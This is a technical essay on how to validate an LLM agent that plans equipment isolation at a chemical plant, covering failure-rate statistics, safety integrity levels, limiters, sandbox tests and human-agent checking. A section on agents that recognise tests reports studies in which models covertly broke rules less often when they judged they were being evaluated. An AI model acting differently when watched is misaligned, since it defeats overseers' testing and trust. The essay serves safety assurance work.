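Repairing the agent after a failure does not turn a failed test into a pass. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the system. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards without the fix causing a failure. Rewording an instruction to the isolation agent is a fix of this kind, so a cautious operator would start counting again from zero.

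### The right mix of plans

The bound applies only to the mix of jobs in the test. The agent in the earlier example, which gets 1 easy plan in 10,000 and 1 hard plan in 100 wrong, fails about 1.1 times in 1,000 in ordinary work. A test of 3,000 easy plans would have no failures 74% of the time, and the operator would then announce a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. A test that matched the mix in ordinary work, with 2,700 easy plans and 300 hard ones, would have no failures only about 4% of the time.

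The simplest way to match the operational profile is to draw work orders at random from the plant's recent jobs, provided next year's jobs are similar.

### Runs that repeat each other

The trials also have to be independent. A tester with 50 work orders might run each one 20 times and report 1,000 trials, but every run of a work order uses the same drawing, and an agent that misreads it once will probably misread it again.

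To see how much such a test is worth, suppose there are n runs in groups of m, and any two runs in a group have correlation ρ, which is 0 if their outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they always match. If a single outcome has variance σ², the sum of one group has variance mσ² from the individual runs plus m(m − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. The average over all n runs then has variance σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]/n. An average over independent runs would have variance σ² divided by their number, so the grouped test is as informative as this many independent runs:

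n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 50 work orders run 20 times each and ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 4.8, so the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 208 independent ones. If none fails, the result supports a failure rate of at most 1.4%, compared with 0.30% for 1,000 independent runs. Repeating the same 50 work orders more times hardly helps, because the effective number of runs can't exceed 50/0.2, or 250. Adding another 50 work orders, also run 20 times each, would double the effective number from 208 to about 417.

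The formula compares variances, so using it in the zero-failure bound is an approximation, though for these numbers it errs on the cautious side. A bigger problem is that testers can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures. They have to take it from earlier tests with failures, or assume the worst case and count only the scenarios. On that count, fifty scenarios without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most 5.8%.

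The two 90% agents discussed earlier are the extreme cases, with ρ = 1 for the one that always fails the same tasks and ρ = 0 for the one that fails at random.

Counting individual steps as trials would be even worse. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that each step of an LLM agent depends on what came before it, so the standard statistical bounds don't apply to steps. If the harness keeps a memory between jobs, whole plans can also depend on each other.

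### What the process industry already asks for

Industrial plants have long set numerical targets for automatic protection, such as a valve that shuts when the pressure gets too high. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts these safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has two failure bands, and the one that applies depends on how often the function has to act.

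Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) gives the standard's three modes. In low-demand mode, the function acts only on demand, and demands come at most once a year. In high-demand mode, they come more than once a year. In continuous mode, the function keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation. The bands below come from *Concepts and Requirements*, a summary of a chapter in Marvin Rausand's textbook on safety-critical systems. The testing columns apply the 3/n rule to the upper end of each band.

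| Level | Low-demand mode: average probability of failure on demand | Clean demands needed | High-demand or continuous mode: dangerous failures per hour | Clean running time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
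| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

The two bands are easy to confuse. Green Hills Software's *IEC 61508 FAQ* lists the low-demand figures under a "per hour" heading, which would allow a SIL 3 system to fail dangerously almost nine times a year. The actual limit for a system in constant use is about once in 1,100 years.

The same confusion could make the isolation agent look safer than it is. One wrong plan in 10,000 looks like SIL 3, but the agent writes plans far more than once a year, so the hourly column is the relevant one. At 2,000 plans a year, it would produce a wrong plan about every five years, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1. This compares only scale, because the levels apply to electronic safety functions and the crew may still catch a wrong plan before it hurts anyone.

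Meeting the target failure rate is also only part of earning a safety integrity level (SIL). *Concepts and Requirements* explains that the calculated failure rates mainly concern hardware. For design faults, which include all software faults, the standard sets qualitative requirements and calls for closer examination of the design, production and test procedures as the level rises. It recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that another part of the same standard states that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

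### Where testing runs out

Littlewood and Strigini worked out how weakly a failure-free record supports predictions about the distant future. Their example was the aviation requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

They used Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. If the observer starts with no idea of the rate and sees t₀ hours without failure, the probability of a further t failure-free hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a thousand failure-free hours gives only even odds of another thousand. Even odds of a billion would take a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. An observer who tests for a thousand hours and wants even odds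 of a million failure-free hours must believe almost from the start that the system is that reliable.

Finding and fixing faults during testing also isn't enough to support a claim of rare failure, because reliability improves more and more slowly. In failure data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that show up most often are removed first, so those that remain rarely show up. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

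Even when many copies are tested at once, a very rare failure can take too long to appear. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated the expected wait for the first failure of a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The wait is over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000.

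Butler and Finelli allow one exception, which the isolation agent partly fits. Testing takes far less time if a system rarely receives inputs in real life but can be run much faster in a test. If an input arrives once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, even the one-in-a-billion target takes 16 days. Twenty copies of the isolation agent, each taking five minutes per plan, could write 30,000 plans in under a week. But somebody also has to judge every answer, as Butler and Finelli warn. At an hour per plan, checking them would take one engineer about 18 years. The test would also need 30,000 different work orders, and the plant has only 2,000 a year.

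*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, is the best-known modern version of the argument and applies the same zero-failure formula to driverless cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing that the cars were 20% safer, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it was real, would take the same fleet 11 billion miles and about 500 years. A bigger fleet would finish sooner but would still have to drive the same total distance. The closer the cars are to human performance, the more miles are needed to show a difference.

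One reply is to count a more common event. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. He read from RAND's graph that this would take about a million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. This assumes that seat belts and airbags would keep a crash from turning fatal as often as they do now. Counting wrong isolation plans instead of injured mechanics takes the same shortcut. It would mislead if the agent's wrong plans were more dangerous than a human planner's, or if crews trusted them more.

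Measurement is still useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. For the isolation agent, testing can support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and 1 in 10,000 is borderline. A claim of a much lower rate needs other evidence as well.

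### Starting from what is already known

Kalra and Paddock assumed that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to the same mailing list, calls this unrealistic, since no developer would put a vehicle on the road without first taking precautions that justify some confidence in its safety. Its author and his colleagues instead asked how much the driving adds to that confidence.

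A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which can require assessors to claim more than they know. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the agent fails at most once in 10,000 plans", and assumes the least favourable probabilities consistent with it.

Call the prior confidence θ, the rate it refers to ε, and the claimed limit b, with b higher than ε. The least favourable arrangement puts all of θ exactly at ε, because lower rates would make a clean test more likely and strengthen the claim. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b, where the claim is false but a clean test is as easy as possible. After n clean plans, the confidence in the claim is at least:

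θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Let ε be 1 in 10,000 and b be 1 in 1,000. With 90% prior confidence, the operator needs about 830 clean plans to reach 95% confidence, compared with 3,000 for the test that used no prior belief. With 50% prior confidence, the operator needs about 3,270, slightly more than that test. If the operator claims 90% prior confidence when the evidence justified only 50%, the 830 clean plans support only about 68% confidence.

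The method therefore depends mostly on justifying θ, and Littlewood and Strigini show how hard that is to do from a developer's track record. If a development method has produced n successes in n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight earlier agents that all met the target of 1 in 10,000, plus a reason to think that the ninth is similar. Showing by testing alone that those eight met the target would have taken about 30,000 plans without a failure for each agent. Engineers can sometimes justify a high θ for a small, simple program by analysing the code. It is difficult to see what would justify a high θ for a new LLM agent, and the message's author accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

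### Testing more of the dangerous cases

Another idea is to spend the test where failures are likely. If 10% of jobs are hard, the tester runs mostly hard ones, then weights the results back to the real mix:

overall rate = 0.9 × easy rate + 0.1 × hard rate

Suppose the operator already knows that the agent gets at most 1 easy plan in 10,000 wrong. The overall error rate then stays below 1 in 1,000 as long as the error rate on hard plans is below 0.91%. About 330 hard plans with no errors are enough to show that, about a ninth as many plans as in the original test.

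The test is shorter only because of what the operator knew about the easy jobs. Without that knowledge, all the failures might be among the easy jobs, and ruling this out takes 2,700 easy plans without a failure. With the 300 hard plans, the total is 3,000 again. Oversampling is still a good way to find faults, but it shortens a zero-failure test only if other evidence covers the cases the tester skipped.

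It also relies on somebody being able to tell which jobs are dangerous. At plant B, a job with a pipe missing from the drawing looks like a simple one. The result also depends on the weights: if hard jobs rise to half of all work, the same test results support a claim no stronger than about 4.6 in 1,000. Kalra and Paddock list accelerated testing and simulation among the methods that could supplement road miles, but warn that uncertainty may remain.

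### Moving the claim to a limiter

The plant can put a much simpler program, a limiter, between the agent and the crew, and try to show that the agent's mistakes almost never get past it, rather than that the agent almost never makes them. *Design for Validation*, a paper on digital flight systems from the early days of the Airbus A320, states the principle that a system's reliability should not depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately.

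In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply the idea to AI. They argue that black-box methods, such as random testing and attempts to provoke failures, give very low confidence in a learned model, so the system's architecture has to compensate. A strongly assured guard works best where a result is hard to construct but easy to check, and isolation planning looks like such a task. The guard could treat the plant's drawing as a network, trace every path from an energy source to where the mechanic will work, and reject any plan that leaves a path without a closed and locked device. Such a guard is ordinary code that an engineer can read and analyse.

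If the agent gets 1 plan in 100 wrong and the limiter misses 1 in 100 of those, 1 in 10,000 of all plans will be wrong and still reach the crew. Showing each of the two rates at 97.5% confidence, so that the combined claim holds at 95%, takes about 370 tests without a failure. But the limiter has to be tested on wrong plans of the kind the agent produces, and an agent that fails once in 100 would have to write about 37,000 plans to supply 370 of them. The tester can invent wrong plans instead, but then has to assume that the invented errors resemble the real ones. The case for a limiter therefore rests more on analysing its code than on testing it.

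Proofs apply to a description of the system and its surroundings, as Littlewood and Strigini note, and the description can be wrong. Suppose the agent gets 1 plan in 100 wrong, and one in five of those errors comes from a pipe missing from the drawing. A flawless limiter that uses the same drawing would pass all of these errors, so 1 plan in 500 would still be wrong. Multiplying the agent's failure rate by the limiter's is valid only if the limiter's misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes. In experiments, separately written versions of the same program tended to fail on the same difficult inputs.

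The rule can also be incomplete. A limiter that checks valves but not the pressure trapped between them would approve a dangerous plan while working exactly as specified. Aviation's record suggests this is the more likely problem. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its safety requirements. They trace the failures, including those behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, to the requirements themselves.

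Bensalem and colleagues (May 2026) propose three separate layers rather than one limiter. One checks a plan against the user's intentions and the rules, another checks whether the agent may act in its current surroundings, and a third monitors the action as it happens. They argue that no single layer can do all of this because the necessary information arrives at different times. In their introduction, they also make the broader claim that testing alone can't provide enough assurance because nobody can list every way an LLM agent might fail. This is a good argument against relying on a checklist of known failures, but it is weaker against random sampling, which bounds the failure rate without anyone having to name the failures. The number of trials required is a stronger objection to relying on tests.

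Their three layers also work differently from a backup, because each covers its own kind of failure and all three have to hold. If each holds 99.9% of the time, given that the earlier ones held, the system is safe 99.7% of the time, which is worse than any layer alone. The paper says that shared failures make its bounds too cautious. This is true when every layer has to work, since failures that coincide spoil fewer jobs than failures spread across separate jobs. For a backup limiter, shared failures make such bounds too optimistic, because a failure gets through when the limiter fails at the same time as the system it backs up.

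The layers don't remove the need for testing, either. Bensalem and colleagues need a failure probability for each layer, and they list estimating these probabilities from an agent's dependent steps as an open problem. They say that if the supplier replaces the model, the structure of the argument stays the same, but the operator has to estimate the probabilities again from new runs. The analysis of a limiter that contains no model would also still hold, but the new model may make different mistakes, and the limiter may catch fewer of them.

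## What can simulation and sandbox tests establish before anyone is exposed to risk?

A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything real. Inside one, a tester can connect the isolation agent to a simulated plant and give it faulty drawings without putting a mechanic at risk. The results are useful only if the test includes the faults that matter and the agent behaves in the simulator as it would at work.

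### From a hazard to a test case

Testers can choose the faults using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes how the analyst works from losses to hazards, then to unsafe control actions, then to the safety constraints that prevent them. A control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller omits it when it is needed, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late.

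Few actions are unsafe in every situation. Closing two valves is right for a pump with two connections but could kill somebody if the pump has a third, so the analyst writes down the condition that makes each action unsafe. The tester then builds that condition into a scenario and uses the safety constraint as the pass criterion. The table lists the conditions, scenarios and pass criteria for three hazards of the invented agent.

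| Hazard | Unsafe action or omission | Condition that makes it unsafe | Injected fault | What the action record must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A live pipe behind the joint | Issuing a plan based on the drawing alone | Somebody added a pipe after the last revision | Stale drawing: testers delete a branch but leave its installation in the modification log | The agent compared the drawing with the log, then asked for a check of the actual pipes |
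| Pressure trapped between closed valves | Leaving out the venting step | The gauge reads zero although the pipe is under pressure | Failed sensor: the reading stays at zero while neighbouring readings move | The plan includes venting and a second, independent check, whatever the gauge reads |
| Another crew loses its isolation | Telling the crew to open a valve to drain a line | The other crew needs that valve to stay shut | Stale permit register: it returns yesterday's list with no error message | The agent checked the date of the list and held back the plan until it had a current one |

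None of these faults produces an explicit signal that something is wrong, whereas most of those in Rabanser and colleagues' robustness test did. Each fault also needs a matching test case without it, because an agent that asked for a pipe check on every job would pass the whole first row, and the planners would soon stop reading its requests.

A harder version of the first case also removes the log entry, so no agent could find the missing pipe from the documents. The only safe response is a standing rule that somebody walks the line whenever nobody has verified the drawing, so a failure may reflect the plant's procedures more than the model.

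These tests measure how often the agent fails when a fault is present. If it handles 300 different stale drawings without producing a wrong plan, that supports a failure rate of at most 1% on such drawings. If 1 job in 50 at plant B involves a stale drawing, these drawings would add at most 2 wrong plans per 10,000 jobs. A tester who waited for stale drawings in ordinary work would need about 15,000 jobs to see 300 of them. People have to establish the 1 in 50 figure by comparing drawings with pipes, because it can't be measured in the simulator. The 1% limit also doesn't carry over to the plant if real omissions are harder to spot than the ones the testers made.

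A hazard missing from the analysis won't be tested. An LLM can help list the hazards, but a plant shouldn't rely on it alone. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) cites a study that found hallucination rates of 8–23% when LLMs reviewed process safety.

### Grading the whole record

The last column of the table covers what the agent did, because a bad procedure can still produce a correct plan. An agent that never opens the modification log will still list the right valves whenever the drawing is current. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend judging agents on broken constraints and the completeness of the record as well as on results. Few benchmarks do this, and in a review that Guerin and colleagues cite, 13 of 15 agent benchmarks used only pass-or-fail task success and none scored safety or security.

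Several routes may lead to a good plan, so graders can't simply compare the agent's steps with one model answer. Guerin and colleagues describe a method called CORE that encodes the acceptable routes as a finite automaton, in effect a flow chart in which each tool call moves the run from one state to the next. For the isolation agent, the chart could allow it to read the drawing, the log and the permit register in any order, but count a violation if it issued a plan before reading all three. The method would also catch an agent that issued a dangerous plan, even if it withdrew the plan a minute later.

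A log shows that the agent opened a file but not whether it used the contents. Testers can check whether it did by running the same job twice, with one relevant entry in the file changed for the second run. If the agent's plan stays the same, it probably ignored the entry.

### What the existing industrial tests cover

Three recent projects come close, in different ways, to the kind of test set a plant might hope to buy, but none of them tests isolation planning.

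*FieldWorkArena* (Takahashi, Moteki and colleagues, 2025) contains 886 tasks built from images, video and manuals. The footage comes from a communications-equipment factory, an electronics warehouse and Japanese shops, where actors played the people on camera. Most tasks test perception, such as counting how often a moving forklift came within two metres of a worker. Others require the agent to decide whether to report an incident, and 54 combine several steps.

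The best of the five models in the main comparison, GPT-5.2 from December 2025, scored 0.52 overall and 0.26 on the combined tasks. People scored 0.74 on a random sample of the perception tasks. Newer models or a better harness may improve the models' scores. For videos longer than 30 seconds, the models saw at most 30 still frames, which leaves gaps of about ten seconds in a five-minute clip. When the team split the videos into shorter chunks, GPT-4o's score on tasks about changing distances rose from 0.41 to 0.50.

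The scores may well be too high for safety work. Takahashi and colleagues found that their grader, itself an LLM, often accepted wrong answers but seldom rejected right ones. The formula also gives partial credit for distances. Suppose workers must stay at least two metres from a forklift, and the model estimates 2.2 metres for a worker who is 1.9 metres away. If the grader accepts this as partly correct, the answer scores 0.84 out of 1, even though anyone relying on it would miss the violation. The test also leaves out the consequences of the agent's actions, because they can't change recorded footage.

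In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (June 2026), Tuan and Sanyal propose having an LLM write test scenarios from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, rules and measures. They compared this method with three simpler prompts across banking, insurance, financial technology and healthcare, producing 60 test suites of 30 scenarios each. They checked the suites against 125 legal requirements and against 25 faults they had planted in agents' instructions, such as a wrong reporting threshold.

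| What the scenario writer received | Requirements covered | Planted faults detected in runs |
|---|---|---|
| Role and industry only | 41% | 48% |
| A set of invented users | 33% | 53% |
| Industry knowledge as loose text | 45% | 57% |
| The same knowledge as an ontology | 48% | 40% |

The ontology clearly beat the invented users on coverage, but its lead over the other two methods could be due to chance. It found 40% of the planted faults, the lowest figure in the last column, though the differences were not statistically significant. The ontology suites did better when two other models wrote the scenarios (51% and 56%). A scenario can evidently mention a rule without revealing that an agent applies it wrongly. Even the best method missed more than four in ten of the planted faults.

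The plant can use planted faults to check its own test set. Engineers could create faulty versions of the isolation agent, for instance by telling one that a single closed valve is always enough, and count how many the scenarios catch. They would learn more from this count than from the number of scenarios or the share of rules covered.

The certificate that Tuan and Sanyal attach to these tests is much less developed. An agent that passes at least 95% of scenarios is approved, one that passes 80–95% goes to a human reviewer, and the rest are rejected. Tuan and Sanyal call these thresholds illustrative, and nobody has calibrated them against real incidents. No agent in the pilot passed 95% of scenarios, and the best coverage was about half the 95% that the certificate is supposed to require. Claude Sonnet 4 judged every suite and also wrote a third of those in the full comparison. Tuan founded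 the company whose platform the study evaluates.

The third project is closest to the plant's own problem but is still mostly a proposal. In October 2026, Guerin and colleagues proposed a benchmark for agents in the remote control rooms of open-pit mines. It would have five types of scenario: bad weather, critical equipment failure, drift from the short-term plan, capacity replanning, and stress tests with failing tools, corrupted sensor feeds and hostile instructions. Dispatchers and superintendents would agree on the correct answers for a reference set, and the developers would check the automatic graders against those answers.

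The pass marks would depend on the agent's authority. An agent that only makes suggestions would have to outperform a dispatcher working without it. One that acts after approval would need to score 90% on task success, weighted by how critical each task is, and 85% on following an acceptable path. Guerin and colleagues think that below 85%, the person approving would have to redo the reasoning, which defeats the purpose. At every level of authority, the agent would have to make no harmful tool calls in safety-critical scenarios.

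Tying pass marks to authority is sensible, but the marks themselves need revision. The paper describes the 90% and 85% as consistent with SIL 2, which allows a dangerous failure on fewer than 1 in 100 demands. A 90% success rate permits ten times as many failures. Not every failed task is dangerous, but the threshold doesn't limit how many are. Zero harmful calls in 30 runs also doesn't rule out a harmful call in almost 1 run in 10.

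The scenario library is still in preparation, and nobody has built the software to run it. A prototype of the agent has run at an operating mine, but the paper reports only cost and delay for four queries and states that it contains no controlled evaluation. The paper's review finds that general lists of agent risks don't cover lockout, permits to work or emergency shutdown, so a chemical plant will have to write those cases itself.

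### Does the simulator match reality?

Simulation tests need an accurate model of the plant as well as good scenarios. To check a simulator, testers run the same systems on matched cases in simulation and in reality, then compare how often each system fails and whether the systems rank in the same order. Someone other than the simulator's builders should then repeat the comparison at another site, because the builders can keep adjusting the simulator until it fits the one site they know.

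Robotics has the best measurements of how well simulated results match real ones. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned short video scans of real rooms into simulated ones and tested general-purpose models that control a robot arm. They ran every model 20 times in each of six real environments at two institutions, and 50 times in each simulated counterpart. The Pearson correlation (r) between real and simulated scores, which is 1 when the two rise together in a perfectly straight line, averaged 0.9 and was never below 0.81.

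An older benchmark called LIBERO did far worse in the same study. Nearly all the models scored 90–95% on it, although their real-world performance ranged from poor to good, so a buyer who looked only at LIBERO would have seen almost no difference between them.

Before the comparison, Jain and colleagues briefly trained each model on about 350 demonstrations from other simulated scenes, because small visual differences, such as missing shadows, disrupted the original versions. Without that training, the correlation was too low to rank the models reliably. They therefore tested slightly altered copies of the original models in simulation. That is reasonable for comparing research prototypes, but a safety case would need evidence that the alteration didn't hide or create failures.

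Other groups report similar agreement, with varying amounts of evidence. *RoboWorld* (2026) uses a neural network to generate the simulated scene, and compares eight models' scores in simulation with their scores on *RoboArena* (2025), a collection of 4,284 runs on real robots. The correlation was 0.989 and improved as the number of trials grew. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 across three tasks. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) bases its comparison on one task and three models. Two models succeeded in both simulation and the real world, and the third failed in both. Random guessing, with success and failure equally likely, would match all three results one time in eight.

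Even the better studies have small samples. Jain and colleagues name four models, and with four points, unrelated scores would give a correlation of 0.81 or more roughly one time in ten. Agreement across all six environments is much harder to attribute to chance. Real-world tests also need enough trials to be a fair standard. *RoboArena* found that conventional tests on a few tasks and scenes don't rank general-purpose robots reliably, so a simulator could disagree with such a test and be right. *X2Real* (2026) adds that institutions differ in hardware and test procedure, which makes results hard to reproduce, so independent sites would first have to agree on a procedure.

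A high correlation also doesn't mean the failure rates match. If three agents fail 1%, 2% and 3% of the time in simulation and 10%, 20% and 30% of the time in reality, the correlation is 1. The simulator ranks the agents correctly but understates their failure rates tenfold. *WorldComposer* reports the more useful result that its data points lay close to the line where simulated and real rates are equal.

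These studies show that simulation can be used to distinguish good robots from mediocre ones on ordinary tasks with rigid objects, though Jain and colleagues say that their simulator does not entirely replace real tests. The findings do not extend to rare failures. Twenty real runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 14%, and nobody has used studies like these to show that a simulator can predict a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

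### Simulated people

The isolation agent also has to talk to people. If it asks a technician which of two pumps needs work, the sandbox has to supply the answer, so developers usually have another LLM play the technician.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how realistically LLMs simulate users. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users dealing with the same agent. The LLMs were too cooperative. They gave all the information at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and adjusted without complaint to agent mistakes that people would object to. On an index of similarity to human users that runs from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating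 users.

Such easy users inflated the agent's success rate, and the size of the error depended on the simulator. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty and averaged the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users. In their main results, the average gap was about 10 percentage points for the closest simulator and 22 for the worst, compared with 8 between two groups of real users. The best simulators therefore came fairly close to real users on outcomes, even though they didn't converse like people.

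*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a more mixed pattern with participants in four countries. Simulated users overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones, and changing the model that played the user moved the success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Testers therefore can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount.

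If a simulated technician at the plant volunteers the full equipment number, testers would not notice an agent that never asks for it. They could instead script some technicians from real conversations, including technicians who confidently give the wrong pump number.

### Agents that recognise a test

Even a faithful simulator gives misleading results if the agent recognises the simulation and acts more carefully in it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best model reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, and both did better on records of agents' work than on records of ordinary chat.

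Recognising a test can also change a model's behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports causal evidence that OpenAI models covertly broke rules less often when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more often when it didn't. Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, and neither involved industrial work, but they are reason enough not to assume that a clean sandbox record will continue in live use.

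Some clues are easy to remove, such as the benchmark's name in the Princeton team's file paths. A technician who is always polite and always gives complete information is probably another. Testers can build cases from real work orders, keeping the typos and dates. They can also compare the agent's habits in sandbox and live jobs. If the invented agent opens the modification log on 98% of sandbox jobs but 80% of similar live jobs, the sandbox results overstate how careful it is, whether or not anyone can show that it recognised the test.

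### The test needs its own hazard analysis

In 2026, agents in misconfigured evaluations reached real organisations. A sandbox is therefore a safety measure that can fail, and the plant should analyse it like any other.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* takes a similar approach, applying STPA to an LLM-based hazard-analysis tool. The analysis found hazards such as an unlogged model call and a report issued with unresolved errors. It led to 29 principles, each tied to a specific enforcement point in the software.

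For the invented plant, the first hazard is a test agent with access to the live permit register. The testers should give the agent no working credentials for live systems, and someone who didn't build the sandbox should confirm before each campaign that the sandbox is closed. A person also needs to be able to stop the run without relying on the agent.

The test materials are also dangerous. A drawing from which testers have deliberately deleted a pipe should never reach a mechanic, but it looks like every other drawing in the archive. Testers can't just stamp it "TEST", because the agent would read the stamp too and could work out that it is being tested. Instead, they can keep the doctored drawings in a store that the live document system can't open, and use separate software to stamp "TEST" on the agent's certificates after it has finished.

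## How should a person and an agent working together be evaluated?

At a real plant, people would check the agent's work, or the agent would check theirs. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that testing an agent alone misstates its safety when its job is to be a second check on people. Safety engineers judge a safeguard by how much it stops that existing safeguards would miss. People get tired, lose focus and grow used to bad habits. Radpour expects a language model to miss different hazards because it does not tire. If so, an agent that spots only 70% of hazards could still make a laboratory much safer, because a hazard goes unnoticed only when both the person and the agent miss it.

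Radpour's main example is *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which asked language models from 2024 and early 2025 to list the dangers in 404 written laboratory scenarios. A model's score was the share of the expected dangers that its list covered. The best model, GPT-4o-mini, averaged 67.85%, and Zhou, Yang and colleagues concluded that current models were far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work.

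Radpour objects to treating 70% as a pass mark. But Zhou and colleagues also advise researchers to use the better models under human oversight, so the two papers disagree less than the criticism suggests. Zhou and colleagues also had uses other than checking in mind. Radpour's argument doesn't cover a model that designs the experiment itself, because that model is no longer a second check.

The only measurement here is how much of an expected list the models covered. Radpour ran no experiment. The paper assumes that a person spots 80% of hazards and an average agent spots 70%, then multiplies their miss rates to get a joint failure rate of 6%, or 15% for a tired person who spots half. This is valid only if the person and the agent miss hazards independently and the person acts on every correct warning. Radpour accepts that people may ignore an agent or trust it too much, and calls correlated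 errors the most dangerous case, but asserts without data that a checking agent's errors remain largely uncorrelated with human lapses.

### When both miss the same hazard

Let p₁ be the chance that the person misses a hazard and p₂ the chance that the agent does. Score each miss as 1 and each detection as 0. The standard deviation of such a score is √(p(1 − p)), and the correlation ρ is the chance that both miss, minus p₁p₂, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives:

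P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the person misses 10% of hazards and the agent misses 20%. If their misses are independent, both miss 2% of hazards, so the agent catches four in five of those the person misses. If their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, both miss 5.6%, and the agent catches fewer than half of those the person misses.

A shared drawing alone can produce a correlation that high. Suppose 5% of hazards at the invented plant B are missing from the drawing, and the planner and the agent both miss all of these. If their other misses are independent and their overall miss rates are still 10% and 20%, then 5.8% of hazards are missed by both. Hazards that are hard for everyone have a similar effect. On average, the models in LabSafety Bench covered 70% of the common hazards but only 53% of the problems with improper operation. If people also find the common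 hazards easier, the agent does best on the hazards where they need the least help.

A recent medical experiment lets us estimate ρ, the correlation between the person's errors and the agent's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered written dermatology questions, then saw an LLM tool's answer with its sources and could revise their own. The study's counts imply that the physicians were wrong at first in 29.2% of 736 decisions, the tool was wrong in 12.5%, and both were wrong in 6.0%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in 3.7%, so ρ was about 0.15.

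The physicians' final answers were wrong 17.4% of the time. This is a large improvement on 29.2%, but it is worse than the tool alone and nearly three times the 6.0% of cases in which both the physician and the tool were wrong at first. The formula describes the best case, where one correct warning from either side is enough. That is a fair model of hazard spotting if somebody investigates every warning, but a physician with two conflicting answers has to choose one and can choose wrongly.

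The person's miss rate may also change when they work with an agent. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which wrong prompts from detection software led readers to miss cancers they had found unaided. In the example with ρ = 0.3, suppose the person starts to rely on the agent and misses 25% of hazards instead of 10%. Both would then miss the same 10.2% of hazards, slightly more than the person used to miss alone.

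### The cost of false alarms

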